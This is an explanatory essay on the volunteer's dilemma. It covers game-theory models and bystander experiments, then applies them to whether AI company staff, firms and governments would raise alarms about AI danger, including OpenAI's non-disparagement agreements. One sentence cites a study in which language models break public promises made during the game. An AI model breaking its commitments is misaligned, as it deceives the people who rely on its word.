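In the volunteer's dilemma, the belief that women volunteer more often than men can sustain itself even when neither has a lower cost or a stronger wish to help. Suppose a man and a woman share a task that benefits each of them by 100 if either does it and costs the volunteer 50. Both think that women volunteer 70% of the time and men 30%. Waiting is then worth an expected 70 to him and 30 to her, while volunteering is worth 50 to either of them. He therefore waits and she volunteers, which is what both expected. This is one of the game's two pure equilibria, and the one in which he volunteers is just as stable.

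Healy and Pate found no significant difference in volunteering between men and women in a game where nobody knew who their partners were. This is what one would expect if gender differences come from beliefs about a visible partner. But women volunteered more often than men in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, so such beliefs may not be the whole cause.

Asking one player to volunteer has a similar effect to a difference in cost, because it singles her out. She learns that somebody expects her to act, and anyone who overhears has more reason to wait. But people ask those they think will agree, so it is hard to separate the effect of being asked from the effect of being expected to say yes.

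The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* advises managers to assign low-status tasks instead of asking for volunteers, and to recognise them in performance reviews. In the game's terms, a reward lowers c for whoever does the work, and an assignment selects one of the pure equilibria without anyone having to guess what colleagues will do. A manager who knows the costs can also give the job to the person with the lowest cost, or rotate it when costs are equal. A group that relies on volunteers may complete the task just as reliably, but the work may fall to the colleague everyone expected to say yes, even if someone else could have done it at lower cost.

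## Tests with a person in need of help

In the money games described so far, the players themselves gain if somebody volunteers. A bystander who helps a stranger gets nothing back, so the game fits her only if she cares about the stranger and expects others to care too. Experimenters can tell players how much money is at stake, but they have to infer how much a bystander values the stranger's welfare from what people do when nobody else can help.

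### Waiting for someone else to act

In Diekmann's game, everyone decides once, at the same time. A bystander at an accident can look around, wait, and step in later if nobody else has. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) analysed such a waiting game in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*. The first person to act bears the burden and ends the game, but delay leaves everyone worse off. According to Bergstrom and colleagues, Jeroen Weesie reached essentially the same result in 1993 for bystanders who can watch one another. Each player decides how long to wait, and the one with the shortest limit acts.

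A bystander who waits avoids having to help at all if someone else steps in first. If nobody does, she still has to help, and the victim is worse off than if she had acted at once.

When the players know each other's costs, the one with the lowest cost should act immediately. Suppose that having the power back is worth 10 to each of two neighbours, less 1 for every minute of darkness, and that a call costs Anna 2 and Ben 6. After four minutes, having the power back is worth only 6 to Ben, so he will never call after that, and Anna would call at once. Shortly before the four minutes are up, Ben can foresee this and will not accept a cost of 6 to have light a few moments sooner, so Anna gains nothing by waiting then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, so Anna calls at the start.

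If neither knows the other's cost of calling, Anna may wait a while in case Ben's is even lower and he calls first. People with higher costs save more when someone else calls, so they will wait longer. The person with the lowest cost therefore still tends to call first, but only after a delay.

Campos-Mercade built a simpler version for the laboratory, in which the bystanders are identical and time passes in whole seconds. A bystander who helps loses 4 points, and the victim loses one point every second until somebody helps. Suppose each bystander values the victim's points as much as her own. If she waits a second and somebody else helps in that second, she loses nothing. If nobody does, she loses 5, because the victim is a point poorer and she again faces a loss of 4. Helping and waiting are equally good when the chance that nobody else helps is four in five.

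This applies Diekmann's equation to each second. Each bystander helps with a probability of 20% in any given second when there are two, but only 7% when there are four, so that the other three together still have a 20% chance of acting. The victim's chance of rescue each second is 36% with two bystanders and 26% with four, and the average wait is 1.8 and 2.9 seconds respectively. A single bystander has nobody to wait for and helps at once. The model therefore predicts that in larger groups each bystander is slower to act and the victim also waits longer.

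### A victim who loses a point a second

Campos-Mercade tested these predictions on 80 people at the University of Copenhagen. He randomly assigned 56 of them to be bystanders ("active" participants) and 24 to be victims ("passive" participants). In each round, a victim with 20 points faced one, two or four bystanders with 24 points each. The victim lost one point per second for up to 20 seconds. The first bystander to help gave up 4 points and stopped the loss. Groups changed after every round.

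In the first seven rounds, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had, with 20 meaning never. The computer compared the choices, and whoever had chosen the lowest number paid. Campos-Mercade could therefore see what every bystander intended to do, even when someone else helped first.

| | One bystander | Two bystanders | Four bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
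| Bystanders who chose to help at once | 60.7% | 17.9% | 11.1% |
| Bystanders who chose never to help | 25.0% | 28.6% | 35.3% |
| Average wait chosen, counting "never" as 20 seconds | 5.6 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Victims who got help | 75.0% | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| Average seconds until help, counting "never" as 20 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Individuals behaved much as the model predicts, waiting longer in larger groups and refusing to help more often in groups of four. But victims did better with more bystanders. The share of victims who got help was significantly higher in both larger groups than with one bystander, though the differences in how soon help came could be due to chance.

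Campos-Mercade's 2020 working paper overstates how much individuals slowed down as the number of bystanders grew. It uses a Cox model, which estimates how likely a person is to act at a given moment if she has not yet done so, and reports that this likelihood was 61.9% lower with two bystanders and 93% lower with four than with one. Those figures come from reading the model's raw coefficients, −0.619 and −0.930, as percentages. The correct reductions are about 46% and 61%, which are still large and statistically clear.

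In seven further rounds, the bystanders watched a real clock and could stop it at any moment. Victims got help 78.6% of the time with one bystander, 87.5% with two and 92.2% with four, so the increase with group size does not depend on people planning their waits in advance.

### What the delay reveals

Free riding and the psychological diffusion of responsibility both predict that fewer people will help in a larger group, but they make different predictions about when people help. Someone who feels less responsible because others are present may decide that preventing the victim's loss is no longer worth 4 points to her. In that case she should not help at all, because her help is worth most at the start and less with every second. Waiting and then giving up the same 4 points makes sense only if somebody else might help first.

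In the experiment, adding a second bystander cut the share who helped at once by 43 percentage points but raised the share who never helped by less than four, so most of the change was from helping at once to helping later. People who were alone rarely postponed helping, since 86% of them helped either immediately or never.

The increase in outright refusals is weaker evidence for diffusion of responsibility than it looks, because the waiting game itself produces some refusals. After 16 seconds, the victim has only 4 points left and helping is no longer worth its cost. A caring bystander in a group of four may plan to let the time run out because she expects somebody else to act long before then.

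Some choices fit neither account. A few people in the larger groups chose to help only after 16 to 19 seconds, when they would pay 4 points to save the victim between 1 and 4. Campos-Mercade suggests that they did not want to see themselves as someone who would never help. If so, part of the delay may come from people who wanted to feel willing to help but hoped someone else would step in first so that they would not have to pay. Their motive would then be self-image rather than concern for the victim.

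The stakes were also small. Four points were worth one Danish krone, about 14 euro cents, so a victim whom nobody helped lost roughly 70 cents in that round. The experiment shows that people will free ride on each other's kindness over small sums, but it does not show whether they would do so while a stranger was choking.

### People who never help

In Diekmann's game, a lone bystander always helps, so adding others can only make help less likely. But in Campos-Mercade's experiment, a quarter of lone bystanders let the victim lose everything. These people also refused to help in 87% of their decisions in groups, compared with 16% for everyone else.

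Campos-Mercade estimates that about 30% of people would never help. If each bystander has a 0.3 chance of being such a person, the probability that all n bystanders are is 0.3ⁿ, which is 30% for one bystander, 9% for two and 0.8% for four. The observed shares of victims who got no help were close to these, at 25%, 7.1% and 1.8%, although the last figure represents a single victim because there were only 56 at each group size. Nearly all the victims who got no help had probably met only people who would never have helped.

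Delay still harmed the victims who got help. They waited about 0.7 seconds with one bystander and about 3 seconds with two or four. The average wait with one bystander was 5.6 seconds, but 5 of those seconds come from the quarter of victims who got no help. A victim was therefore better off with a single bystander who cared than with several, but could not know beforehand whether a single bystander would care.

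Campos-Mercade considered whether mistakes could explain why the larger groups did better, as they can in the quantal response account of the money games. He thought mistakes were too rare, because people chose so consistently when alone. He also rejected the idea that some people simply enjoy helping. If a quarter of bystanders always helped at once, the chance of immediate rescue should have risen with group size, but it fell from 61% with one bystander to 34% with two or four. No bystander chose to help immediately in every round.

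### People who want to be the one who helps

Bergstrom and colleagues found people who seem to enjoy helping. In their experiment, all but one member of each group received a 10-dollar bonus. In some sessions, any of the others could give up 1 dollar so that the member without a bonus received 9 dollars. In other sessions, they could give up 4 dollars so that this member received 6. Members had 30 seconds to volunteer, and only the earliest volunteer paid. Nobody learned whether others had volunteered.

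Delay did not harm the unlucky member here, so a person who cared only that the money was paid should have volunteered at the last moment, to give everybody else the chance to pay first. Volunteering at the first moment makes sense only for someone who would rather pay than have another person do it. Bergstrom and colleagues call such people "let-me-do-it" types. They call those who refuse even when nobody else can help "no-not-me" types. Most of the rest were "last-resort" types, who would help if nobody else did.

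| Cost of helping | Payer's identity | "Let-me-do-it" | "No-not-me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | Secret | 22% | 21% |
| 1 dollar | Announced | 36% | 17% |
| 4 dollars | Secret | 15% | 40% |
| 4 dollars | Announced | 19% | 42% |

Announcing who had paid made people more eager to help when helping cost little. Raising the cost roughly doubled the number who refused outright. The number of other possible helpers did not significantly change the share of people who volunteered immediately. This matters for large groups because, if 15% of people volunteer immediately whatever the others do, a group of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

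The percentages describe choices, however, and the same person may be eager in one round but not in the next. The researchers asked volunteers whether they would want their own money taken if somebody else had offered at the same time. In three of the four versions, more than three quarters of those who volunteered at the first moment said yes. In the fourth, where helping cost 4 dollars and the payer's name was announced, only about half did. Some of those people may have thought they should volunteer promptly but still hoped not to pay.

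Choices in the laboratory had some connection with behavior outside it. People who had joined a bone marrow registry were 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer at the first moment, although this result rests on 23 registrants. Blood donors were 10 percentage points more likely to volunteer at the last moment. Bergstrom and colleagues think the difference between the two groups reflects how much each donor is needed. A blood donor may believe that supplies will run short without her, whereas only about one in fifteen new marrow registrants has an immune type that the registry lacks. Most registrants are therefore offering something that somebody else could provide. But they may not know this when they sign up, and a person who believes she might be a stranger's only match has no reason to leave the job to others.

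### Expecting others to help

In the volunteer's dilemma, people also hold back because they expect others to help. Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, tested for this expectation. They matched one participant who had no money with seven who had 10 pounds each, and let each of the seven decide whether to give and how much. In one version, the computer picked one of the givers, if there were any, and carried out that gift. In the other, it picked one of the seven at random and carried out that person's choice, even if it was to give nothing, so nobody could leave the giving to somebody else.

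When people could rely on each other, 33% gave, compared with 44% when they could not (p ≈ 0.07). The recipient still did much better when they could, with expected earnings of £2.55 against £1.44, because one giver among seven was enough. The rules nearly guaranteed this, since giving would have had to fall from 44% to below 8% for the recipient's chance of getting anything to be lower. Both versions had seven possible givers, so the comparison does not show what one person would do alone.

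Participants who gave nothing expected fewer of the others to give than the givers expected, so their beliefs did not look like free riding. Similarly, the online workers who declined extra work had been less confident that a teammate would do it. A separate group of 122 people rated giving nothing as equally inappropriate in both versions, so there was no sign that relying on others had made refusal more acceptable.

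Reported beliefs are poor evidence, though, because people tend to assume that others resemble them, so a stingy person expects others to be stingy. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, avoided this problem by changing what people knew about the others. He gave 378 participants in Hamburg 10 euros each and had them decide, alone or in groups of two or three, whether to pay 3 euros. If at least one person paid, a recipient with nothing got 5 euros. He recorded who paid when no one else could, then sorted participants into pools of six and told them how many in their pool had done so.

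Some of the people who had paid when alone ended up in pools that averaged 5.1 such payers out of six, and others in pools that averaged 1.5. The table shows how often these people paid when they decided again.

| Pool | Deciding alone | One of two | One of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly willing people | 85% | 52% | 40% |
| Mostly unwilling people | 85% | 69% | 60% |

The pool made no difference to people who decided alone, so being among generous or ungenerous people did not by itself change how much they cared about the recipient. When someone else could pay, willing people held back more if they had reason to think their partners were willing too, as the game predicts. After allowing for the order of the rounds and earlier choices, the gaps between the pools are 12 points in pairs and 16 in groups of three, and neither is likely to be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence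 that people free ride on each other's concern for a stranger.

### When a group does worse than one person

The same paper works out when this free riding is bad enough to make a group less reliable than a single bystander. Suppose that a share g of people would help if nobody else could, and the rest never would. A bystander chosen at random helps with probability g when alone. In a group, the willing people volunteer more often if they know that others may be unwilling, until the average rate across the whole group is the same as in Diekmann's game. The group's chance of success is then also the same as in Diekmann's game, and g drops out of it. A group therefore does worse than one person only if

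g > 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

where b is what the rescue is worth to a willing person. If the cost of helping is half that benefit, the threshold is 75% for a pair and 65% for a group of three. Suppose 80% of people are willing. A single bystander helps 80% of the time, and a pair succeeds only 75% of the time. If 60% are willing, the single bystander's rate drops to 60% but the pair still manages 75%, because each willing person now volunteers five times in six. If very few are willing, they all act whenever they are present, and a larger group is simply more likely to include one.

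Diekmann's game is the special case in which g is 1. The formula assumes that willing people care as much in a group as they do alone. If being in a group made them care so little that the cost of helping outweighed the benefit, nobody in a group would ever help. Campos-Mercade notes that this happened in only 2 of 91 earlier bystander studies.

In the last part of his experiment, participants decided whether to help for each possible number of willing people in their pool of six. When one of the six was willing, pairs helped the recipient 19 percentage points more often than one person did, and groups of three helped 29 points more often. When all six were willing, one person helped 18 points more often than a pair and 9 points more often than a group of three. One person and a group did about equally well when five of the six (83%) were willing.

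On whistleblowing, Campos-Mercade concludes that a group of witnesses is more likely than a lone witness to produce a report if few employees would risk retaliation, but less likely if most would.

### Evidence from the field

Campos-Mercade tested whether the rule holds outside the laboratory using the bystander studies that Peter Fischer and colleagues had reviewed in 2011. For 80 of them, he could compare the chance that a lone bystander would help with the chance that at least one member of a group would. The chance was higher for the group in 48 studies and for the lone bystander in 32. Groups tended to do worse when lone bystanders helped more than about 80% of the time. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, lone listeners helped at close to that rate, and the victim's calculated chance of help hardly changed with the number of listeners.

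Campos-Mercade warns that the pattern would appear to some extent even if the theory were wrong. If unusually many lone subjects in a small study happen to help, the study overestimates both the lone rate and the lone person's advantage over the group, and such errors create a link between the two by themselves. The lone rate also accounts for only a fifth of the variation between studies.

He points out that 80% is close to the 83% from his laboratory, but the two figures measure different things. The 83% is the share of people in the pool who had paid once when alone. When people in such a pool faced the decision alone again, only about 60% paid, because many earlier payers changed their minds. The laboratory turning point was therefore nearer 60% than 80% when measured the way the field studies measure it. The evidence supports the direction of the rule better than it supports any particular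 threshold.

E-mail requests resemble the game more closely than street emergencies do, because the recipients cannot see one another's reactions and one answer is usually enough. Campos-Mercade cites a 2002 study of such requests by Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam as a case in which a group was more likely than one person to produce the desired result. His rule would explain this if few people answer a stranger's e-mail even when they are its only recipient. He also cites Philpot and colleagues, who analyzed surveillance footage from several countries and found that victims of public conflicts were more likely to get help when more people were present.

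None of these studies shows why an individual bystander held back. Field researchers see whether somebody helps, but they seldom learn what that person thought was happening, what she expected others to do, or whether she would have acted alone. Free riding, diffusion of responsibility, pluralistic ignorance and fear of looking foolish all make people less likely to help when others are present, so comparing people who are alone with people in groups measures only the combined effect. The chance that someone in a group helps also depends on how many of its members would never have helped.

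Delay is also harder to interpret in the field than in Campos-Mercade's experiment, where bystanders saw the victim's loss on the screen and had nothing to work out. Darley and Latané's students took about three times as long to report the seizure when they thought four others were listening as when they thought they were alone. That resembles a waiting game, but a student shut in her room could not see whether anybody else had acted. Unless she heard help arrive, she could not learn by waiting whether she was still needed. She may have delayed because she was counting on the others to act, or she may still have been undecided, as Darley and Latané suspected from the students' trembling hands.

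## Whether the game describes an AI alarm

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say it could kill everyone. Many more, inside companies and governments, may see evidence of danger before the public does. One of them could raise an AI alarm, meaning a warning, disclosure or halt in response to such evidence. Whoever raised it would make a sacrifice, while everyone might benefit. This sounds like a volunteer's dilemma, in which people who all know of a danger may keep quiet because each expects someone else to speak.

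Hardly anyone seems to have argued explicitly that the volunteer's dilemma describes an AI alarm. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) has nine language models play the game in groups of 3 to 10, but it measures how often they break public promises. That rate varied by only 5.9 percentage points with group size and showed no trend. The closest arguments are remarks about whistleblowers in general, made by Campos-Mercade and in the 2025 paper on cost synergies.

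Writers on AI have mostly used models other than the volunteer's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that coordination failures keep leading researchers' warnings from slowing AI development. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns of a prisoner's dilemma in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

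### The game's assumptions

An AI alarm is a volunteer's dilemma only if five conditions hold. The table shows how they apply to an AI company's employee, a company and a government.

| Assumption | Employee | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several parties see the same danger | Often, within a team | In general terms, but each tests its own models | Only if companies share what they find |
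| One alarm is enough | Perhaps, for a disclosure | Perhaps for a disclosure, not for a halt | At home, but not abroad |
| Everyone benefits | Not colleagues who doubt the danger | Not if it expects to win the race safely | Not if it fears a rival state more |
| Whoever acts pays | Yes | Yes for a halt, little for a warning | Yes, in growth and influence |
| Each prefers that another pay | Usually | Yes, and a rival's halt also gives it the lead | Yes, for the same reason |

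Many people inside the companies share the general fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing at full speed for much longer.

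But people can share a fear without having the same evidence. If a test of an unreleased model goes badly, a handful of employees may know, but unlike Diekmann's players, none of them can be sure how seriously the others take it. Governments may not even fear the same danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". A government that thinks this way would see an alarm that slows its own companies as harmful.

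Whether one alarm is enough depends on the kind of alarm. A disclosure works like the call to the electricity company, since a second disclosure adds little once the facts are public. But an article on the legal site Lawfare argues that a halt by one company alone would accomplish little, and cites Anthropic's own view that this "would change who the front-runner is".

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme that would make one alarm enough. A developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work too. Nobody resumes until safety thresholds are met. Raising the alarm would also put a developer at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals would pause too. In the scheme's simplest version, however, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure keeps developers to it.

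The cost c is clearest for employees. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) assumes that a developer's main interest is keeping her job and that ethical AI comes second. It argues that expecting developers to overcome this conflict without support is unrealistic, and that none of the usual models of social dilemmas fits because the conflict is between an employee and her employer. The volunteer's dilemma leaves out the employer, or at most counts its retaliation as part of c. But an employer can change c, and will raise it if it wants employees to stay silent.

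Companies can warn about AI while giving up very little, and a company that gives up nothing is not a volunteer in the game's sense, however alarming its warning. Axios notes that AI companies have spent years warning about their technology while building it became extremely profitable. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the industry of lobbying against the rules its public statements seem to invite.

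The companies do seem to want someone else to act. Axios reports that they are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. But a company that asks for a rule binding everyone, itself included, is offering to share the burden if the others do too, whereas a free rider hopes to avoid it entirely.

### How much silence free riding can explain

Suppose that the danger is certain, that an alarm would avert it, and that averting it is worth 100 times the cost of the alarm to each player. Because the chance that nobody acts stays below c/b, somebody raises the alarm at least 99% of the time, however many players there are. With five players, all stay silent only about 0.3% of the time. A benefit of 100 times the cost is modest if the danger could kill the players. Free riding alone therefore cannot explain silence among players who are sure of such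 a danger and sure that a warning would end it.

Real parties are unsure whether the danger is real and whether anyone will heed an alarm. Suppose they put the chance of the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.1. The benefit of 100 requires both, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 2. The cost stays at 1 because whoever raises the alarm bears it either way. The cost-benefit ratio rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and five parties all stay silent about 42% of the time.

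| Chance danger is real | Chance alarm is heeded | Effective benefit | Silence, one party | Silence, two parties | Silence, five parties | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 0% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0% | 69% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

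In the last row, the effective benefit is less than the cost, so nobody acts, not even a party that is alone. Free riding does not cause this silence, and changing the number of parties would not affect it. In groups of five, free riding produces silence more than one time in ten only if the effective benefit is between 1 and about 6.3 times the cost. Within that range, small improvements matter a lot. In the third row, halving the cost would reduce the chance of silence among five parties from 42% to 18%, as would doubling the chance that an alarm is heeded.

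The calculation assumes that the authorities will heed either every alarm or none, so a second alarm makes no difference. If each alarm instead had an independent 10% chance of being heeded, the authorities would ignore the first four 66% of the time. A fifth alarm would then be worth 2 × 0.66, or about 1.3, which is more than the cost of raising it. All five parties would speak, and free riding would not appear until the group had eight members. The authorities would still ignore all five alarms 59% of the time.

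The recipients of a warning might also act only if a second party confirms it. The alarm then needs two volunteers, and everyone staying silent is an equilibrium however large the benefit.

The parties may also disagree about how likely the danger is. Suppose their estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, so that the average is still 0.2, and nobody changes her mind because others disagree. Only parties with estimates above a cutoff speak, and the cutoff rises as the group grows. With the same benefit, cost and 10% chance of being heeded, the chance that nobody speaks is 25% for any group size, from one party to five hundred. Each party in a larger group is more inclined to wait, but the group is also more likely to include someone who is very worried, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. Differences in belief work like the private costs discussed earlier, and could make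 a larger group safer if some people were certain enough to act whatever the others did.

### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI, explained inaction differently in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in the *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He started from the smoke experiment described earlier. In another version of it, only 10% of students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported the smoke.

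Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm gets people out of a building even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argued that there will be no such signal for AGI. Every sign that it is close will be open to dispute, and people who wait until it is acceptable to worry will wait until it is too late to help much.

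He attributes the students' inaction to pluralistic ignorance, but he gives embarrassment a large role. In his view, people mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt about the danger. He suggests that people imagine everyone on Earth gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years and agrees on what to do about it. If they would then find it much easier to act, uncertainty about the date was not really holding them back.

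The people in this account have not yet agreed that anyone needs to act, so they are not waiting for a volunteer. The two accounts also call for opposite remedies. Learning that her colleagues will stay silent makes a free rider more likely to act, but it makes a person who looks to others to judge the danger less likely to act.

Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research project AI Impacts, agrees that the fear of being judged makes people too slow to respond to risks, but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a fire alarm, the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She thinks alarms work partly by giving people a reason to leave that does not depend on their own judgment, such as an authority's order.

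Grace expects concern about AI to grow gradually, as evidence accumulates and "brave people" call the problem early and accept the embarrassment. Those people are volunteers in the game's sense. If each of them makes it less embarrassing for the next person to speak, then people can avoid some of the embarrassment by waiting for somebody else to go first, and free riding returns. Her account resembles the waiting game, in which help usually comes, but late.

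Embarrassment looks like a weaker explanation in 2026 than it did in 2017, at least inside the companies. A researcher has little reason to fear that colleagues will find her worry absurd when the head of alignment science has published an estimate of the chance of human extinction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. But signing alongside 1,200 others is much less risky for each person than speaking alone, so the petition is poor evidence that anyone would raise an alarm at personal risk. Open worry also has not produced the agreement on how to respond that Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm provides.

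### When stopping alone helps nobody

That Axios report describes a growing view that development may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing alone. This is a different game from the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 10. Unless both halt, each loses an expected 8 from the danger or, in a second version, 20. Each has an even chance of winning if both race, and a company that races alone wins for certain.

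| This company's choice | Loss of 8, rival races | Loss of 8, rival halts | Loss of 20, rival races | Loss of 20, rival halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −3 | 2 | −15 | −10 |
| Halt | −8 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

With a loss of 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both halted. With a loss of 20, it is an assurance game, because a company does better by halting if its rival halts and by racing if its rival races. Each then needs only to be confident that the other will stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the usual prisoner's dilemma label, which in this example is right only if the prize is worth more than the expected loss.

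In both versions, a company that halts while its rival races gives up an expected 5 and prevents nothing. But in the volunteer's dilemma, a player who is sure that nobody else will act does better by acting. A company that races because its rival will race is therefore not free riding.

When the rival races, the company suffers the same loss from the danger whether it races or halts, so that loss does not affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result in a fuller model, in which the winner keeps the prize and everyone shares the loss from a catastrophe. It concludes that warning shots alone will not stop the race, however large the potential loss. In that model, making a developer privately liable for twice each player's share of the loss would restore the socially best timing.

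A race also affects the chance that anybody acts on an alarm. One employee's disclosure might be enough, as a single volunteer's act is in the game, if it could lead a government to restrain every competitor. But if no authority can bind the competitors, they may all come to believe the danger is real and still not change what they do. The chance that anybody acts on the alarm is then close to zero, and so is the effective benefit.

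### When too many people act

The volunteer's dilemma predicts too few alarms, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a situation that leads to too many. Each of several people can alone take a step that affects everybody. They all care only about the common good, and each takes the step if her own estimate of its value is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the person with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the step is taken.

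Suppose the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. A larger group is more likely to act because no member holds back on account of the others.

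If the step is an alarm about a safe system, the model predicts more false alarms as more people gain access to the evidence. False alarms can waste resources and may make later alarms easier to ignore. But the harmful step could also be the release of a dangerous system. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the curse to AI companies, arguing that even purely altruistic firms become more likely to take a mistaken, harmful action as their number grows. Adding companies would then increase both needless alarms and reckless releases.

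Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for example by pooling information, taking a vote or deferring to an institution. They also work out how much a rational person should raise her threshold for acting if she cannot communicate with the others. In one example, the value of the step and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can take the step, she should go ahead if her estimate is above zero. With two people the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four, 1.

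Someone who is willing to raise an alarm but unsure whether it is warranted becomes less likely to raise it as the group grows. The same is true of a free rider, but for a different reason. Her alarm matters only if nobody else raises one, and in that case the others' silence suggests that she is mistaken. A lower rate of individual alarms in large organisations would therefore not show that anyone was leaving the job to a colleague.

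Bostrom and colleagues discuss whistleblowing as an objection to their case for conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have voted differently and that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than harmful ones. They also concede that, if other forces already make people too reluctant to act, the unilateralist's curse may bring the number of initiatives closer to the right level. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes their remarks about the historical record as a concession that it does not support their case. An employee who expects to lose her job for speaking is already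 under strong pressure to conform, and advice to defer to her colleagues would add to it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Free riders and careful judges both raise alarms less often in larger groups, so counting alarms by group size will not distinguish the two accounts. It is more useful to look at what happens after someone else has raised an alarm, and at which changes make alarms more common.

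| Reason for silence | Effect of another party's alarm | Change that should produce more alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Less reason to raise the same one | Learning that nobody else will speak |
| Low chance of being heeded | None, unless somebody heeds it | An authority with the power to respond |
| Pluralistic ignorance | More willingness to speak | Learning that colleagues are privately worried |
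| Race between companies | Rivals carry on | A commitment that binds rivals too |
| Caution about being wrong | More confidence that the danger is real | Sharing the evidence and checking it together |

Several alarms after a first one would be evidence against simple free riding, but they would not establish pluralistic ignorance. Retaliating against a second whistleblower may be harder than against the first, so she may risk less, and a warning that gets results encourages others by showing that someone is listening. Similarly, a company that resumes work when its rivals refuse to stop has behaved as the race model predicts, but it may have resumed because it decided that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

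Anonymous surveys of people with access to the same evidence would distinguish the accounts better. Researchers could ask each person how dangerous she thinks a system is, how dangerous she believes her colleagues think it is, whether she would report it if she were the only one who knew, and whether she expects a colleague to report it. Pluralistic ignorance would appear as a gap between what people believe and what they think others believe. If someone would not report the danger even if she were the only one who knew, she has judged the personal consequences too severe or the chance of being heeded too low. A free rider would be worried and willing to report the danger if nobody else could, but would not have reported it because she expects a colleague to.

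Researchers could also copy Campos-Mercade's Hamburg experiment by telling some employees that most of their colleagues would speak up and others that few would. Free riders should be less willing to report when they hear that most would. Public cases cannot provide this evidence because they cover people who spoke up and the consequences they faced, while an employee who left the job to a colleague usually goes unrecorded.

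## AI company staff: what speaking out has cost

The public cases are more informative about people who spoke up than about those who stayed silent. They show what the first group expected to lose, how much control the employer had over that loss, and what followed. In the game's terms, they are mainly evidence about the cost c and the chance that anyone heeds an alarm.

### Shares in exchange for silence

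In early 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused expected to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance team, quit that April and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million.

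At that price, a former employee who thought her warning had a one in a hundred chance of making a difference would have to value that difference at more than $200 million for speaking to be worthwhile, even if she knew nobody else would speak.

William Saunders, a safety researcher who had left in February, did sign, to keep the right to sell his shares. By the time he talked to TIME in June, the risk had fallen. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Saunders said the company had also told him it did not intend to enforce his agreement. He still thought he might never be able to access shares worth millions, since OpenAI could go back on its word.

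Kokotajlo's refusal and the publicity about the agreements left other people with less to lose by speaking. This gives people a reason to let somebody else go first, as does the embarrassment Grace describes.

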